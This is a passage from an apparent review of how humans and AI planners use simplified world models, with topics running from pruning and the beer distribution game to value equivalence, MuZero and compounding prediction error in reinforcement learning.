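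### Dropping unlikely and unpleasant branches

The number of possible futures multiplies with every step, and people cope partly by pruning, which means not considering some of them at all. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, studied this in 57 younger and 50 older adults, who steered a spaceship among six planets to collect fuel. On each of three steps, they could move to the next planet, which always worked, or jump. A jump reached its target 90% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other, and otherwise landed on one of the target's two neighbours.

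Planning for every outcome means following $4^3 = 64$ branches, while assuming that every jump will succeed leaves only $2^3 = 8$. In simulations, pruning the other branches did not affect performance when jumps usually worked, and preserved 89% of it when they worked half the time. Models that pruned this way fitted both age groups better than models that followed every branch. People apparently pruned in both conditions, even in the noisier one, where it meant ignoring half of what could happen.

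Whether it is safe to ignore unlikely outcomes depends on how bad they could be. No planet in the game could do much more damage than the others, so ignoring an outcome with a 5% chance did little harm, but the same rule would also ignore a 5% chance of disaster.

Besides pruning, the participants undervalued risky jumps. In the fitted model, a 90% chance of 100 points is worth about 75 points to the average younger adult and 36 to the average older one. Undervaluing risk this way saves no effort, and it lowered the score in simulations.

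People also prune unpleasant branches of a plan, refusing to think past a large loss. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues had 46 people plan sequences of two to eight moves among six boxes, where each move gained or lost money. One kind of move brought a large loss but could open the way to a gain of 140. The loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the first group, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so pruning cost nothing. In the other two groups, pruning could cost a lot because the gain exceeded the loss.

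All three groups tended to stop evaluating a sequence, or "prune" it, when they came to a large loss. In 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this didn't explain the pruning. They also pruned just as much when doing so left them worse off. They could accept the loss in a short, profitable sequence, but often avoided that same sequence when it came at the end of a longer one. Huys and colleagues conclude that this pruning is a reflex.

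### Is simplifying rational?

Many of these researchers argue that people simplify because thinking takes effort, and that people strike a sensible balance between effort and results. This is called resource rationality. A person can be resource-rational and still act on a false model, as long as a better model would take more effort than it was worth.

Whether a simplification is optimal depends on what it is compared with. In the maze studies, the researchers calculated the optimum by assuming that the real maze is known, that their list of obstacles is complete, that the person finds the best plan for each simplified version of the maze, and that thinking about an obstacle takes as much effort as making one move. Suppose overlooking an obstacle leads to a detour of three extra moves. A rational planner includes the obstacle if thinking about it takes as much effort as one move, but ignores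 it if thinking about it takes as much effort as four. The experiments didn't measure this effort separately. But Ho and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust the assumed effort afterward to fit the results.

Chen and colleagues showed that the best planning method can depend on the penalties for computing and for holding objects in memory. They varied both penalties while running several methods on 40 random mazes. Their just-in-time method was best for most combinations. Value-guided construal was best only when computing had no penalty and the memory penalty was low. When the computing penalty was high and the memory penalty low, the best method was to include every obstacle from the start.

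People sometimes stay stuck in one way of seeing a problem, which is called functional fixedness. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) explains this partly by the effort of switching from one representation to another, which can make even stubbornness look rational. This explanation may well be right, and the paper supports it with two preregistered studies. But a theory that can explain every failure by adding another kind of effort needs an independent way to measure that effort, or no behaviour could count against it.

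The reflexive pruning is harder to reconcile with this view, because people kept doing it even when it lost them money. A defender could reply that checking whether pruning is worthwhile would itself take thought, and that a fixed rule might be the best policy over a lifetime. The experiment doesn't test this possibility. Similarly, Sass and colleagues can't tell whether their participants weighed the pros and cons of pruning unlikely branches or simply reacted to the low probabilities. They note that nobody has explained how a planner could estimate the benefit of pruning without much computation.

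The evidence better supports the weaker claim that people usually adjust how they simplify in the direction that improves their results, as they did when the boats changed and when the chests became less predictable. They also have some tendencies that don't change, at least within an hour or two of play.

In all of these tasks, people also avoid the hardest part of modelling the world, which is working out what it contains and how it behaves. The mazes showed every obstacle, and all the obstacles worked the same way. A construal could leave out a true relation, but it couldn't include a false one or lack one that nobody had thought of. A person who forgot a wall could look at the screen again, but the courier who has never heard of tides has no such display to check. The objects in Chen and colleagues' displays stayed still until the person had answered, and only a few of them mattered.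 *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which applies value-guided construal to driving, notes that earlier work had kept to simple, discrete tasks for experimental control.

Players of the chest game also knew the odds and could do nothing to reduce the randomness. Outside the laboratory, people are often uncertain because they haven't yet found something out. Lei and colleagues expect that in such cases greater uncertainty could make people think harder, because thinking or exploring might reduce it.

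## When do crude models serve people well, and when do they fail them?

When a maze is fully visible, leaving obstacles out of one's model of it saves effort but doesn't improve the plan. Outside the laboratory, people have to learn a model's details from limited experience, so a simpler model can be more accurate as well as easier to use.

### Why less detail can predict better

Suppose the courier's bridge is open with probability 0.6 from Monday to Wednesday and 0.4 on Thursday and Friday. A detailed model has a separate estimate for each weekday. A crude model has a single estimate for the whole week, which will settle near 0.52 and be wrong every day. But after two weeks, each of the detailed estimates is based on only two mornings. There is a 36% chance that the bridge was open on both Mondays, in which case the courier will conclude that it is always open on Mondays.

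Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Learning from different samples of the same size can give different estimates. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of those estimates. Variance is how widely the estimates scatter around that average. Noise is the randomness that no model could predict. The table leaves out the noise and gives the mean squared error of the courier's estimates, averaged over the five days.

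| Weeks of data | Separate estimate for each day | One estimate for the week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The daily estimates have no bias, so all their error is variance, which shrinks as data accumulate. The weekly estimate has little variance but a permanent bias. It is more accurate than the daily estimates for the first 20 weeks, and it also leads to better decisions early on. The tunnel is faster on all five days because the bridge is never open more than 75% of the time. After two weeks, a courier using the weekly estimate has about a 7% chance of wrongly preferring the bridge. A courier using daily estimates has a 36% chance of making that mistake on each of the first three days and a 16% chance on each of the other two.

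In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this trade-off to explain why rules of thumb work. They fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple degree-4 polynomial gave the best predictions for new observations. They also invented a climate whose true curve had degree 3. There, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true shape.

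Take-the-best is a rule of thumb for choosing between two options using a single piece of evidence. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, they choose that city. Otherwise they move on to the next cue. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on 20 sets of real data. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better, while using an average of 2.4 cues instead of 7.7. Counting the cues in favour of each option also beat regression.

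Nick Chater and colleagues then tested take-the-best on city sizes against a neural network and other flexible methods. It matched or beat them with training samples of up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with larger samples. Brighton later pointed out that this test had included the cities used for training, which favours methods that overfit, or learn accidents of the sample. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

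Take-the-best ignores any overlap between cues, which usually keeps its variance low. But Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with unrelated cues where a version of the rule that checked for overlap predicted better. The original rule had no bias there but more variance. Whether a crude rule works therefore depends on the environment as well as the amount of data.

### Dividing money equally

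Investors face the same trade-off. The standard method, mean-variance optimisation, looks for the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk. For 25 assets, it needs estimates of 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, which describe how the returns fluctuate and move together. An investor who puts an equal share into each asset needs none of these estimates.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models, including some designed to reduce estimation error. It tested the portfolios on seven datasets, using returns that the models had not used. No model was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures: return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

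DeMiguel and colleagues used figures based on the US stock market to estimate how much data the optimising models would need to do better than equal shares. The models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, and few investors would expect a market to behave the same way for that long.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal shares are still hard to beat. Other researchers say they have found optimising rules that beat equal shares. Li examines 13 of these rules and warns that results from a few datasets may depend on which datasets the researchers chose. Optimisation may also be useful in moderation. Brandouy, Mathieu and Veryzhenko (2012), in *Optimal Portfolio Diversification?*, had artificial investors compete in a simulated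 market and found that the best long-run strategy always combined optimisation with a simple spread of assets.

### Aiming, catching and judging balance

A baseball player can catch a high ball without predicting where it will land. As Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, the player watches the ball and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. Because they watch the ball the whole time, they can get to the right place without a model of its flight or any estimate of its speed, its spin or the wind.

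People also seem to allow for their own aiming errors. In an experiment by Trommershäuser and colleagues, people earned money by quickly touching a green circle on a screen and lost money if they touched a red circle that partly overlapped it. They aimed a little away from the red circle, and each person earned between 92% and 107% of the amount expected from the best possible aim. These earnings suggest that people have an accurate model of their own errors, but the evidence is weak because someone with a badly wrong model would do almost as well. In *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) calculated that a person who thought their finger was equally likely to land anywhere within a fixed circle would still earn 97% of the maximum.

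Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the model more directly. Eighteen people each made 300 fast reaches to a target. Everyone's errors spread more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. The participants then saw pairs of shapes and chose the one that would be easier to hit. Eight people mostly chose the shape with the larger area, as if their aim didn't matter. Of the other ten, eight chose as if their errors spread equally in all directions.

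In a second experiment, 12 new people practised twice as much. They made one set of choices without feedback, and then another in which they reached for each target they chose and saw where their finger landed. With this feedback, nobody chose by area any more. But five of the six people who had clearly misjudged the shape of their errors before did not improve.

In the game with the red and green circles, how much a wrong model reduces a person's earnings depends on the direction of the error. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a person who thinks the variance of their reaches is a quarter of its true value would still earn 96% of the maximum, while someone who thinks it is four times the true value would earn only 74%. The layout of the game matters too. In a version by Wu and colleagues with two penalty circles, the best place to aim was inside one of them, and people no longer did close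 to their best. Their earlier success may have come from a sensible habit of aiming away from penalties.

People's judgments of balance also suggest an imprecise model. In *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, Huang and Liu (2024) showed ten people simulated stacks of blocks collapsing under gravity that pulled at an angle. People judged fewer collapses to be normal as the angle increased, but the change was gradual, and they still accepted about half of the collapses at 20 degrees. Huang and Liu conclude that people's internal model of gravity contains a range of directions centred on straight down.

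A second group rated the stability of 60 stacks. They expected more collapses than a simulation with exact gravity produced, but a simulation with the noisy gravity from the first experiment matched their ratings with almost no bias. The noise could also explain why tall objects look unstable. A cube tips over only if gravity tilts by more than 45 degrees, while a block three times as tall as it is wide tips at about 18 degrees.

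In Huang and Liu's simulations, the noisy model classified 80% of stacks correctly and the exact model 95%. But the noisy model reached its best accuracy after only 27% of the simulated time, compared with 75% for the exact one. Someone walking below a cliff is usually better off with a quick false alarm than a late correct answer. Huang and Liu acknowledge that exact gravity combined with other noise, such as imperfect vision, would fit people's judgments equally well, so the imprecision may not be in people's model of gravity.

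### Ordering again before the first order arrives

To drive in a nail, a person can hit it, check whether it still sticks out, and hit it again. This rule ignores actions that have not yet had their effect, which does no harm with a nail because each blow works at once. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) imagines a hungry diner who follows the same rule in a restaurant. The diner orders a meal, is still hungry when the waiter next passes, and orders another. By the time the first meal arrives, several more are on their way.

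Sterman studied this mistake with the beer distribution game, in which four people run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and place new ones. Beer usually takes three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in storage costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players may not discuss their plans.

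The teams, made up of students and business executives, tended to run short of beer, then order too much and have to store it. In the 11 games with reliable records, the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, although customers never bought more than eight. Average costs were ten times those of Sterman's benchmark, a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had, with settings chosen to minimise costs.

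Sterman found that a version of the same rule described the players' own orders well. Leaving out the condition that orders can't be negative, it is

$$\text{order} = D + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta L)$$

where $D$ is the demand that the player expects, $S'$ is a target, $S$ is the stock in hand and $L$ is the beer already on order. The number $\alpha$ is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and $\beta$ is how much of the beer on order they take into account. The best value of $\beta$ is 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only 5 of the 44 were above two-thirds.

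A low $\beta$ can lead a shop owner to order too much beer. For example, a shop sells four cases a week, is 12 cases below its target, and waits three weeks for deliveries. An owner with a $\beta$ of 0 ignores the beer on order. If this owner tries to close the whole gap each week, they order 16 cases in the first week and again in the second and third, because the shortage is still there. The first delivery ends the shortage, and the next two leave the shop with 24 cases too many. An owner who counts the beer on order asks for 16 cases once and four a week after that.

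After the game, most players thought customer demand had risen and then collapsed. Their sketches of it peaked at between 12 and 40 cases. Many said they needed better forecasts, but even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignores earlier orders from ordering too much. Because the players blamed the customers instead of their own ordering, more practice might not have helped them much.

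Sensible protection against unknown demand does not fully explain the players' swings in orders. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) reports an experiment in which everyone was told the probabilities of different levels of demand and the usual practical reasons for orders to fluctuate were removed. The swings still grew along the supply chain. Outside the game, managers are unlikely to forget what they have ordered. Sterman suggests that the problem in real markets is instead that each firm knows little about what its competitors have under way. Property developers, for example, may all respond to the same shortage of offices without knowing how many the others are building.

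### Confusing a total with its rate of change

A system can confuse people even when it has no delays. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

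The first answer requires no arithmetic. More people entered than left up to minute 13, and more left than entered afterward, so the store was fullest at minute 13. But 29% of the students chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest. They seem to have assumed that a total (a stock) follows the same pattern as the flows that change it, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic.

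The same mistake matters for public policy. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, the world was emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them from the air. Even if it had cut emissions by a third, concentrations would have kept rising. *Interpreting time-series COVID data* applies the same reasoning to an epidemic, treating active cases as the stock and new cases as the inflow. Active cases can therefore keep growing after new cases start to fall.

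Presenting the data as a table, text or bar chart made little difference, and neither did replacing the store with a bathtub. In another experiment, Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly. The students learned which answers were wrong but not why. Only 16% knew on the first try when the store was fullest, and some had still not worked everything out after an hour.

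Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, object that these tasks test how people handle graphs and numbers. They gave people verbal questions instead, such as what to do with the tap to keep the water level constant in a leaking bathtub. On average, 86% answered correctly, from 98% on the bathtub question to 70% on one about carbon dioxide. In a small test with the text version of the store problem, telling people how many customers were inside at the start raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 80%, although they didn't need this number to solve the problem.

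Most people therefore understand that a bathtub fills when more water comes in than goes out. The verbal questions were also easier because people only had to choose one of three answers and didn't have to follow changes over time. But the answers show that the difficulty is largely in applying a familiar principle to a series of figures, which anyone managing a warehouse or a budget has to do.

### Governing a simulated region

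The psychologist Dietrich Dörner's computer simulations, described in *The Logic of Failure*, combined delays and accumulation with many other connections. In one, 12 people each governed Tanaland, a fictional region in Africa inhabited by farmers and herders, with almost unlimited power. Most of them improved farming and medical care, and life got better for some years. But the population grew faster and faster while the food supply grew steadily, and many of the runs ended in famine.

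Dörner's colleagues asked 48 people to serve as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town, for ten simulated years. The successful mayors asked more often why things happened, and they tested their ideas before relying on them. The unsuccessful ones tended to treat their first guesses as facts and jump from one problem to another. This comparison can't show whether testing ideas caused the success, because the better mayors may have differed in other ways. The results also depend on the researchers' equations, so a person could do badly because their picture of a town was poor or because it differed from the programmers' picture.

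### The conditions for success

People in the beer game failed because their ordering rule didn't fully account for beer they had ordered but not yet received, not because the rule was simple. The benchmark rule was just as simple, but it counted that beer. More data can reduce the variance of a model's estimates, but it doesn't by itself add a missing cause to the model.

Feedback is most useful when it comes quickly and can clearly be traced to one action. A person who reaches for a target sees at once how far they missed, and gets hundreds of attempts. A beer game player places about 30 orders, and each delivery arrives weeks later, after the other players' decisions have also changed the situation. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, agreed that it needs an environment with stable regularities and enough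 practice to learn them.

Even good feedback doesn't correct every error. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw hundreds of their own misses without learning how those misses were distributed, possibly because this mistake rarely hurt their results much and so nothing drew their attention to it. A stable environment doesn't guarantee an accurate model either. Customers in the beer game bought the same amount every week after the fifth, but the players created fluctuations themselves and mistook them for changes in demand.

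Splitting money equally among assets works without these conditions because the investor doesn't learn the shares from experience. Market feedback is slow and noisy, and markets change, which hurts investors who rely on past returns. An equal split avoids that problem and limits the damage from a bad investment, since each of 25 assets starts with 4% of the money.

These tasks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each condition contributes. But delay makes mistakes harder to correct, because people may repeat a mistake several times before they see its first result. This matters more when they can't undo the damage. A brewery with too much beer can stop ordering and sell what it has, but the rulers of Tanaland couldn't reverse a famine once they understood its cause.

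## Which prediction errors change a decision?

A courier can be wrong about the bridge and still choose the faster road, so not every prediction error changes a decision. Engineers usually train and compare learned world models by their average prediction error, which counts harmless errors along with harmful ones. They also tend to measure this error on recorded behaviour, so it may be a poor measure of how well a model predicts the results of actions that an agent considers but seldom takes.

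### Models that agree on value

Bellman's equation uses the transition model only to average the values of the possible next states, so a model can predict the wrong state and still give the right value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze that has a reward of 1 at the exit. If the discount factor is 0.9, any square three moves from the exit is worth $0.9^3$, or 0.73. If moving left leads to one such square but the model predicts another, the value of the predicted square is still 0.73.

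Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a set of policies and a set of value functions. A learned model with transitions $\hat P$ and rewards $\hat R$ is value equivalent to the true one if, for every policy $\pi$ and value function $v$ in those sets, and in every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

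A planner that uses only those policies and value functions will get the same results from either model. Like the construals that people form in mazes, a value-equivalent model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the plan. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a misspecification chosen to suit the task.

The definition matters most for models too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model with the best fit to observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size could be. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained to get values right generally led to better policies than models trained to fit transitions. The advantage was largest for the models with the least capacity.

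However, the equivalence covers only the chosen policies and value functions. Adding more of them rules out more false models, until only the true one is left.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that is the best-known one to learn such a model. MuZero converts the game board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. For each action it imagines, it predicts the reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state it also predicts the value (how good the position is) and the policy (which moves a search would recommend). Training adjusts the whole network to make its reward, value and policy predictions accurate for several imagined steps. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state, or even contain enough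 information to redraw the screen.

Without being given the rules, MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games. In Go, it searched as effectively as a program with a perfect model, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds it had in training.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero after training it on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The test compared the rewards MuZero predicted for short action sequences with the real ones. The predictions were least accurate for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, so MuZero's success doesn't show that its model is value equivalent for every policy.

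MuZero's search normally favours moves to which its policy network gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed that preference, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, planning failed completely in two of the three tasks. In the third, it did much worse than planning with the true dynamics. MuZero therefore seems to plan well partly because its search mostly explores moves whose outcomes its model predicts accurately.

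### Moving error while holding its total fixed

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied how much it matters which parts of a state a model predicts wrongly. They built a small world in which they knew which parts were relevant. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, pass through the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe each state, and six of them affect the best action: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays fixed, a switch that flips on every move, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

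The researchers made 48 models by adding random noise to the predictions of the true dynamics. They set the noise separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, so they could find models with nearly the same total error but a different split between the two. They also trained seven neural networks on recorded moves, for a total of 55 models. With each of the 48 noisy models, the planner predicted the end state of all 256 sequences of four moves and looked up the true value of each predicted state. It then took the first move of the best sequence and replanned.

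They measured error over ten predicted steps, averaged over many starting points:

$$E = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2$$

$\hat s_{t,j}$ is the model's prediction for number $j$ at step $t$, and $s_{t,j}$ is its true value. For total error, every weight $w_j$ is 1/12. For decision-relevant error, the six irrelevant numbers have zero weight, and each relevant number's weight depends on how much changing that number alters the best achievable value. Giving the relevant numbers equal weights worked just as well.

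The table shows seven of the 48 noisy models. Relevant noise is measured in grid cells, and irrelevant noise is measured on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1.

| Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 97% |
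| 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The models in the second and last rows differ by only 1% in total error, yet one succeeds 97% of the time and the other 37%. The model in the third row has 12 times as much total error as the one in the last row and still succeeds 97% of the time.

Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. For decision-relevant error, it was −0.84.

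This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others cannot affect it. Total error would also have correlated more strongly with success if the researchers had varied the irrelevant noise less. The experiment shows that average error can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens with the models engineers use in practice.

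### Why small errors can be harmless

Relevant noise of 0.10 also did not hurt performance. The planner rounds each predicted coordinate to the nearest cell before looking up its value, which removes any error smaller than half a cell. Wang and colleagues proved that if every prediction along the imagined paths rounds to the correct cell, the agent acts as it would with a perfect model.

A rough calculation shows why success then falls so quickly. If the noise adds up over four imagined moves, its typical size doubles. A coordinate has about a 1% chance of rounding to the wrong cell when the noise per move is 0.10, a 21% chance when it is 0.20, and a nearly 50% chance when it is 0.35.

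An error in the courier's belief likewise matters only if it puts the belief on the wrong side of 0.75. But the margin for error is the same everywhere in the grid, because the true positions are always at the centre of a cell, while the courier's margin shrinks as the true figure gets closer to the threshold. How accurate a model must be therefore depends on how close the true situation is to a point where the best action changes.

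### Errors that affect every option equally

If the courier overestimates both journeys by five minutes, the faster road still looks faster. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors of this kind in four larger families of models on four simulated control tasks. The researchers compared the predicted and actual results of 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting points per task. They then split the squared error into a part shared by all 300 predictions and a part that differed between them.

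The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, replacing the smaller part with the truth improved the choice of actions more than replacing the larger part, even though it left more total error. The other ten of the 16 combinations were inconclusive on at least one measure.

A shared error can still change the decision, because these planners choose the action whose predicted result is closest to a target. Suppose the target is at 0 and two actions would lead to 1 and −2, so the first is better. A model that adds 2 to both predictions gives 3 and 0, so the planner picks the second. In a separate test on another model, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared part of the error helped more on two tasks.

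Models with similar errors on recorded actions can differ in how well they rank plans. In *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One set of models learned only from demonstrations, while the other also learned what happens after altered versions of the demonstrated actions. Their errors on new demonstrations were almost identical, at 0.011 and 0.012. But when the models ranked 256 possible plans, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.49 for the first set and 0.80 for the second. With the better of two search methods, the block covered 44% of the target on average using the first set and 78% using the second. Planning with the second set still did no better than a policy that imitated the demonstrations, which also reached 78%.

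Planners sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to prediction. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three versions of a model in a simple two-room world. The more accurate versions did better when the goal was 25 steps away, but the least accurate one did best at 100 steps. Singh trained each of his own models only once, so the order might be partly luck. But a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), also concludes that prediction does not limit planning there. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planners can fail even with a perfect simulator when the target is more steps away than they plan ahead.

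### Rare events and unknown relevance

Decision-relevant error is still an average, so it can hide a failure at one crucial moment. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves from the key-and-door world that rarely included picking up the key. For the moment of pickup, the network predicted 0.19 for whether the agent had the key, where anything below 0.5 means the agent does not have it. The planner therefore treated the door as impossible to open, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on this value was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data.

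Neither measure ranked the seven trained networks reliably. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, meaning that networks with larger errors tended to succeed more often, although seven networks are too few to conclude much. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error had learned to predict only the relevant numbers, and it succeeded 4% of the time. When it planned, its predictions drifted away from the kind of data it had learned from.

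Outside a purpose-built world, someone also has to work out which features are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data by learning a value function and measuring how much its output changed when they altered each number. This method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error did. Even the small mistake of counting the fixed colour as relevant weakened the correlation for the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

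### What happens when the goal changes

In a second task, the colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. One model predicted the colour unreliably, and another predicted the flipping switch unreliably. The first had slightly less total error, and the agent had succeeded 97% of the time with either model on the original task. On the new task, with both models unchanged, the agent's success rate fell to 82% with the first model, mostly because it walked into the hazard, and stayed at 97% with the second.

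Value equivalence has the same limitation. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method, makes this explicit by treating two predicted states as interchangeable only if they are equally good for reaching a particular goal. Suppose the maze gets a new exit, one move from the square where the agent actually arrives and five from the square the model predicts. The true value is now 0.9, but the model gives 0.59.

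Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero on new tasks with a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, it succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks but only 26.5% of the time on new ones. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. The researchers suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the agent also had to work out what each new task was. Adding image reconstruction to the model's training made little difference.

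Training on several goals can help, because each one adds constraints on the model. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite world without randomness, the values for a single goal are almost always enough to identify the true transitions. The maze is an exception because some of its squares have exactly equal values. In a world with randomness, the proof may require as many goals as there are states.

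In practice, fewer goals can be enough to recover a useful model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then inferred a model of the arm from the agents' value functions. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal for goals the agents had never been trained on, including reaching a particular joint speed. The arm's motion had no randomness, and the agents could see its full state. The researchers also extracted the model and planned with it themselves, so the result doesn't show that an agent would use this knowledge when given a new goal.

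Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make the reward depend only on named features of the state, so that an agent can take on a new goal defined by those features without further experience. The features must still include whatever the new goal depends on. A courier who has modelled only travel times may know that a wedding cake must arrive intact but cannot predict which road will damage it.

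## How do longer plans and wider search magnify model error?

A model that is accurate enough for one decision can still mislead a planner that looks far ahead or compares many plans. In a long plan, later predictions build on earlier ones, including their errors. In a wide search, the planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value, which is often one the model overrates.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

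To look several steps ahead, a planner usually predicts the next state, then predicts again from that prediction. Errors in early predictions therefore carry into later ones, and engineers call the resulting growth in error compounding error. How fast it grows depends on what the world does to small differences. A small difference shrinks when two marbles released a centimetre apart in a bowl roll to the bottom, but grows when two billiard balls strike a third at slightly different points and move off in quite different directions.

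Suppose that a gap between two nearby states grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step, and that each prediction adds a fresh error of at most $e$. After $k$ steps the total error is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

For a robot whose model misjudges its position by up to 1 cm per step, the formula gives these limits:

| Steps predicted | Gaps shrink ($L = 0.8$) | Gaps stay the same ($L = 1$) | Gaps grow ($L = 1.2$) |
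|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 1.9 m |
| 50 | 5.0 cm | 50 cm | 455 m |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar formula and warns that long predictions can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink them.

Real models differ a lot in how fast their error grows as they predict further ahead. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four of them on simulated tasks. One, MoSim, had fairly low error over short stretches, but its error then grew exponentially, perhaps because it predicts each state only from the one before. The other three models' errors grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, error fell with time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

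Models that describe the world in words can have the same problem. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserted a made-up fact into a model's description of a situation. The effect of the false fact persisted when the model fed each predicted state into the next prediction, but faded when the model reasoned to the final state without reusing predicted states.

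### From wrong predictions to wrong values

Planning depends more on accurate values than on accurate positions. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value, given the model's error on single steps.

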